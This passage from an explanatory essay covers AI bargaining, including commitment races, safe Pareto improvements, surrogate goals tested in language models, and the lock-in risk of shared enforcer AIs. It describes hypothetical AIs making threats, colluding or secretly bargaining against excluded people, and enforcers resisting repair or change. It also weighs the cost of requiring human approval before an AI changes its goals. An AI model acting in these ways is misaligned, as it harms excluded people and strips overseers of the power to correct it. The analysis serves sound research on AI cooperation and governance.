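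Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is a big one. The argument shows that AIs can gain from hasty commitments, but not that capable AIs will make them. Still, simple remedies can fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that saw the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each AI has a reason to leave it out.

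### Making failed bargains less harmful

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a way to limit the damage without deciding who should yield. They call it a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off however the bargaining turns out.

In the story, each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default the commissions send soldiers, because an army can always overrun an unarmed rival. The two parliaments could instead order their commissions to send only unarmed envoys, and to treat a clash between envoys as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choices with the same apparent payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

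If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, both do so one time in sixteen. In that case, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because the change never does harm and helps whenever both sides make demands. Each parliament must make its order conditional on the other's, or one country could send an army against the other's envoys.

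A *surrogate goal* applies a similar idea to threats. A might make its AI treat the public burning of a particular flag as being as bad as losing 30 units. If B loses slightly less by burning the flag than by attacking, B does better by threatening to burn the flag. A's AI should give in as often as it would have to the original threat, but A loses only a flag when the AI refuses.

B must believe that the AI really wants to avoid this. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a key obstacle, since the two sides may not know how the new threat compares with the old one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests four ways of giving language models such goals. The simplest is an instruction in the prompt. The model should respond to threats against the flag as it would to real ones, but must not spend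 A's money on guarding flags.

Programs can also renegotiate after their demands clash. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs are deciding what values to give a successor. One demands half the influence over those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to seize control without using the device. That outcome would still be terrible, but better for both than the device being triggered.

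A party that knows failure has become harmless may demand more. If a commission in the desert story knew that a clash of envoys was really worth 1, demanding would be better for it than yielding, whatever the other side did. It might then demand the desert even from a country that had not joined the scheme, and start a war. The other side will therefore want proof that joining won't make its rival more aggressive.

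DiGiovanni and colleagues proved their guarantee for renegotiating programs by assuming that both sides choose their programs independently, can read each other's programs exactly, and don't expect anyone to punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats these assumptions as open research problems. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead studies promises, such as a promise to disarm, where the other side can see afterwards if they were broken, so the parties may not need to read code.

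The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Aliceland, one of the two countries in the story, would prefer a version that gives it the desert whenever the envoys clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a country can often gain even if it accepts whichever improvement the other proposes, because any good one prevents the war.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to the method. In its version of chicken, a crash gives each player −9, and every other outcome gives the two players a total of 6. The players bind themselves not to crash and write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If both write "dare", they choose a safe outcome but pay an outsider a total of 24, so each still ends up with −9 and has the same reason to be cautious as before.

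The players sell the right to this payment in advance. If each writes "dare" one time in six, both write it one time in 36, and the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players share this money, so they gain from a danger they have removed. Rival states would also need a way to make themselves pay the outsider, because an outsider could not force two great powers to pay on its own.

In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use, because the players then had money to divide.

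None of these methods helps a party that has already made an irrevocable demand without leaving room for them. In practice, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore mainly wants to stop AI developers or early AIs from accidentally ruling these methods out. For example, a rule that an AI may never change its goals without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when it cannot reach anyone.

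### Bargains that leave people out

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should worry less about giving AIs the right values and more about sharing good laws with them. AIs with different aims would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and those laws could also protect people.

The argument works if AIs would endanger their own property by seizing people's. Suppose the law is worth 50 units to a group of AIs, and people own 20 units that the AIs could take. If taking them has an even chance of destroying the AIs' trust in the law, the AIs would lose an average of 25 units to gain 20, so they do better to leave people alone.

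Dai replied in 2019 that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. They could take the 20 units without risking the 50. Efforts to preserve today's legal institutions in an age of AI would then do little to protect people.

In the discussion that followed, one participant added to the comparison with colonial Africa by imagining a Native American prophet who expected the laws that kept the peace among Europeans to protect the tribe too. Under the prophet's plan, the tribe would register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. The prophet would have been disastrously wrong, because European powers could fight each other constantly and still cooperate against outsiders, as they did in China during the Boxer Rebellion.

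These cases show that rivals can exclude a third party without being at peace with each other, but not that exclusion is inevitable. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, although it lost territory to both. People also have an advantage that colonised peoples lacked, because people are building the AIs and can still decide what those AIs may agree to.

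Critics of Dai's argument expect AIs to get better at coordinating only gradually. Today's AIs cannot merge, and people will probably hand over important decisions when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people. If AIs began to act as a bloc, people could notice the harm while it was still small and reverse course. The critics also point out that even powerful groups usually do better by working within the law than by fighting everyone else.

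Experiments with current models support part of this view. Most of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested rarely cooperated until software enforced their contracts. Rivals who build a system to enforce their own treaty might therefore also give their AIs the means to coordinate with each other, as Consensus-1 does for the AIs' secret bargain in *AI 2027*.

Gradual progress also helps only if people can see it and are willing to stop. Each improvement in coordination may be profitable, and a state that gave it up could fall behind. It would be more reliable to write people's rights into the agreement while people still control the AIs, and to prevent the enforcer from accepting terms that people have not read. People outside the negotiations would still depend on the governments taking part.

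### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Human institutions change even when their founders don't want them to. Officials die, successors reinterpret the rules, and rebels or invaders sometimes overthrow the whole institution. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as people at nearly all mental work could remove most of these causes of change. If most of the world's economic and military power supported an institution run by such AIs, they thought it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

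Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work.

1. The founders write a constitution and build an AI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. They give the AI enough power to do so.
3. They store copies of its model weights in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. When the working AIs learn and change, the institution reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

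The last step distinguishes this from a written constitution, because the institution could ask an exact copy of its first enforcer what an unclear phrase meant, while judges have to guess what dead founders meant. Storing copies also protects well against accidents. If each of ten copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in a century, and the institution replaces any it loses, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

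Critics doubt that any group could keep its power and aims unchanged for so long. The argument also assumes that developers will be able to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. But rivals cannot trust an AI to enforce a treaty until developers can do this. Progress that made the treaty safe to sign would therefore also make its mistakes easier to preserve.

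The United States Constitution protected two bargains from amendment but set an expiry date for only one. The framers barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment that would lift this restriction earlier. Congress's ban took effect the day the restriction expired. The framers also guaranteed every state an equal vote in the Senate unless the state agreed to give it up, and that guarantee still applies.

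#### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it also gives each side a reason to prepare for the day the agreement ends. If a treaty bans a weapon that takes two years to build, both sides may want to start building it two years before the treaty expires. An enforcer can stop that, but they can still train engineers and buy equipment. If A expects to be much stronger when the treaty ends, B may also doubt that a temporary peace is worth having, for the same reason Fearon gave to explain preventive war.

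A shorter agreement gives the parties less reason to hold out for better terms, but a ten-year term reduces hard bargaining only a little. In the earlier example, A would have to gain about 1.7 extra units a year from a ten-year deal for a year's holdout to be worthwhile, compared with slightly more than 1 from a permanent deal.

#### Amendments

If A and B can change the agreement only together, the power to amend it barely weakens their commitment to each other, because either side can refuse a change that would hurt it. But A could threaten B until B agrees to an amendment, so the agreement protects B only to the extent that it prevents such threats. A waiting period before each amendment takes effect would give B time to withdraw its consent once the threat had passed.

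This rule does not protect people outside the agreement. If A and B both benefit from a clause that harms a third country, neither has a reason to change it. An outside court could review such clauses, but if it could cancel them, A and B would have to trust the court as well as the enforcer.

#### Narrow mandates

Rivals could also give the enforcer a small task, such as keeping certain weapons out of orbit. The promise can then be permanent without locking in everything else, and the parties are less likely to misjudge a simple rule than a plan for the whole future. But they may compete instead in areas the rule doesn't cover. An enforcer also needs enough power to survive an attack by either side, which could be more than its task would otherwise require.

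A first agreement can protect against mistakes with the least loss of commitment if it has a narrow mandate and allows amendment by mutual consent. An expiry date weakens commitment more, but it is the only one of these three safeguards that ends a bad agreement even when one party wants to keep it.

### One system for everyone

When both sides depend on one AI to enforce their agreement, a flaw in it affects both. A thief who gains control of it may also gain control of everything it guards, so it would be a more valuable target than either side's own AI.

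A fault in a shared tool can disrupt many unrelated organizations at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, affecting airlines, hospitals and banks. Engineers could repair those machines because the software could not block the repairs, but an enforcer built to resist tampering might treat a repair as an attack.

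Separate systems are also dangerous. *The polarity problem* examines whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. If there are several, they may threaten one another, their owners may neglect safety to keep up, and a war between the systems could harm everyone.

Neither a shared AI nor a set of competing AIs is safer in every case. Suppose a shared AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, while competing AIs have a 2 per cent chance of starting a war. Over 50 years, the chance of disaster is about 39 per cent with the shared AI and 64 per cent with the competing AIs. But if a war would destroy 30 per cent of what people value and a failed shared AI would destroy all of it, the expected loss each year is 0.6 per cent with the competing AIs and 1 per cent with the shared AI. In this example, which uses invented numbers, merging makes disaster less likely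 but raises the expected loss, so a lower chance of war is not enough to justify a merger.

Rivals could reduce the danger by using three enforcers built by different teams and requiring at least two to agree before any of them acts. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that two or more are flawed is about 0.7 per cent. The calculation fails if all three teams use the same chips, training data or methods. The enforcers would also need to be separate enough that a thief could not take over two of them in the same way.

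### How much of this needs a merger?

The four dangers arise at different stages.

| | Rivals only inspect each other's AIs | Rivals share an enforcer | Rivals merge their AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and commitment races | Possible as soon as an AI can show that it is bound | The enforcer can forbid threats, but rivals may race before it starts work | The two sides can no longer threaten each other, but the merged AI can threaten outsiders |
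| Exclusion of people | AIs may make side deals, but overseers can still change them | Depends on who wrote the terms and who can amend them | Greatest, because people may have no separate AI to defend them |
| Permanent mistakes | Limited, because each side can replace its own AI | Serious if the enforcer resists change | Serious, and hardest to reverse |
| A single point of failure | Mainly in shared inspection equipment | In the enforcer and whatever it controls | In everything both sides handed over |

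The risks of permanent mistakes and a single point of failure come mostly from giving one system power that its owners cannot take back. Rivals can largely avoid both by keeping their own AIs and limiting what any shared system controls.

Threats need much less than agreements do, because inspection alone can make a threat believable if the AI's owner can't easily change the AI afterwards. An overseer's power to correct an AI therefore weakens its threats as well as its promises. If rivals remove that power to make their agreements more reliable, they should first settle what will happen when their AIs' demands conflict.
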